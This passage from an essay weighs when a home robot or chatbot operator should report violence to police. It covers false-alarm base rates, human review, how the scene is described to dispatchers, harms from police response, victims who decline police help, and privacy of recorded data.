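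The problem is far worse for a company that scans conversations for users planning to kill. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning a massacre. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other users would flag about 48 planners and 50,000 other people, including crime novelists and people who are afraid of someone else. OpenAI's old threshold was too strict, but the company had good reason not to send the police every violent conversation.

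An alarm that is probably false can still be worth raising. In the starting case there are about 21 false alarms for every true one, so calling is worthwhile if a true alarm does more than about 21 times as much good as a false one does harm. That could easily be true when someone's life is in danger. But the calculation assumes that the police keep answering, and experience with burglar alarms suggests they may not. Rana Sampson's guide for American police, *False Burglar Alarms*, estimates that between 94 and 98 per cent of burglar-alarm calls are false, similar to the share in the starting case. In 2000, Salt Lake City's police stopped responding to burglar alarms unless somebody had confirmed a problem at the scene.

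### Checking before calling

Human review can remove many false alarms. If a reviewer is as accurate as the detector in the starting case and makes mistakes independently of it, the share of alarms that are real rises from 4.5 to about 69 per cent. But the reviewer also dismisses some real attacks, so about 98 in every 1,000 are missed instead of 50. Review also takes time, and careful reviewers can still reach the wrong decision, as OpenAI's did.

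The robot could also ask the people in front of it before calling, as Apple's crash detection does. When an iPhone or Apple Watch detects what seems to be a serious crash, it sounds an alarm and calls the emergency services if nobody responds. This lets a conscious driver cancel a mistaken call, but skiers often don't notice the alarm through their clothes. *The New York Times* reported that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 185 such automated calls between 13 and 22 January 2023. Those calls took up time that dispatchers needed for real emergencies.

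Asking is harder in a fight because the aggressor can answer too. If the robot hears only raised voices, it should ask whether anyone wants help. If it sees a knife or someone being strangled, it should call first and ask questions while the line is open. The dispatcher can then act as the human reviewer, especially if the robot can send live pictures, and the review doesn't delay the call.

The robot's description of the scene to the dispatcher matters as much as its decision to call. In August 2014 a shopper at a Walmart in Beavercreek, Ohio, told the emergency line that a man was pointing a gun at people. The man, John Crawford III, was holding an air rifle from the store's shelves while he talked on his phone. A police officer shot and killed him. A robot that reports "a woman is attacking a man with a knife" could put B's life, or A's, at similar risk. If it instead reports "two people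 are holding the same knife, and I didn't see who picked it up", officers have a reason to be careful with both.

### What happens when the police arrive

Police can end an attack that a robot can't, but calling them carries risks even when nobody has reported a weapon. In 2019 a neighbour in Fort Worth, Texas, called a non-emergency line to have someone check on Atatiana Jefferson, whose front door was open late at night. An officer shot her through her bedroom window.

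Deaths like these are rare compared with the number of calls. The longer-term effects of police action are harder to judge. In the Minneapolis domestic violence experiment of the early 1980s, Lawrence Sherman and Richard Berk (1984) had officers respond at random by arresting the suspect, sending him away for a few hours or giving advice. According to police records, 10 per cent of arrested suspects were violent again within six months, compared with 19 per cent after advice and 24 per cent after being sent away.

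A later experiment in Milwaukee is more worrying. Sherman and Heather Harris (2015) found that, 23 years on, victims whose partners had been arrested were 64 per cent more likely to have died than victims whose partners had only been warned. Most of the deaths were not murders, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Both experiments compared what officers did after they arrived, so they can't tell us whether the victims would have been safer if nobody had called. But they do show that a call can have consequences that neither the robot nor the victim controls.

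### Victims who don't want the police

Lakisha Briggs rented a home in Norristown, Pennsylvania, where a local ordinance put tenants at risk of eviction after repeated police visits for "disorderly behavior", including domestic violence. In June 2012 her former boyfriend stabbed her in the neck with broken glass. She begged a neighbour not to call the police because she was afraid of losing her home. The neighbour called anyway, and a helicopter took Briggs to hospital. Within days, the town was pressing her landlord to evict her. She sued, and the town later repealed the ordinance and paid a settlement.

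The neighbour was right to call, because Briggs could have died. But Briggs had correctly predicted the consequences, and a robot that assumed she was confused or just protecting her attacker would have misunderstood her. Other victims fear deportation, losing their children, or what their partner will do once he is released.

If nobody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the robot should normally respect an adult victim's wish not to involve the police. It should ask her when the other person can't hear, since her answer may otherwise be forced. It could also offer to contact a friend or a domestic violence helpline. If someone is holding a knife to her throat, the robot should call the police even if she objects, because saving her life matters more than avoiding an eviction or a court case. Some victims will face serious consequences as a result, so the company should explain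 the rule before anyone brings the robot home. Residents could also choose in advance whom the robot contacts about less serious incidents, as long as each of them can do so privately.

### Who gets to listen?

A robot can't notice a fight without watching or listening, so even a good reporting rule gives the robot's maker a reason to monitor people at home. Processing sound and pictures on the robot itself, and deleting them unless it detects serious danger, would reduce the risk to privacy. Sending every argument to a review team abroad would catch more mistakes, but few households would accept the loss of privacy if they understood it.

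A company's records can also be hard for anyone else to obtain. British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the province, as Weichel reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). In October the company went to court to challenge an order by the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). If a company may read private conversations to decide whether to ban someone, an independent body should be able to check how it made that decision, although the company can have good reasons to resist a broad demand for those conversations.

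When a robot calls the police, it should share live video with the dispatcher only until the call ends. The dispatcher needs to see the kitchen while A and B are fighting over the knife, but one call should not give the police a permanent camera in the house. Officers who want the recording can ask a court for it.
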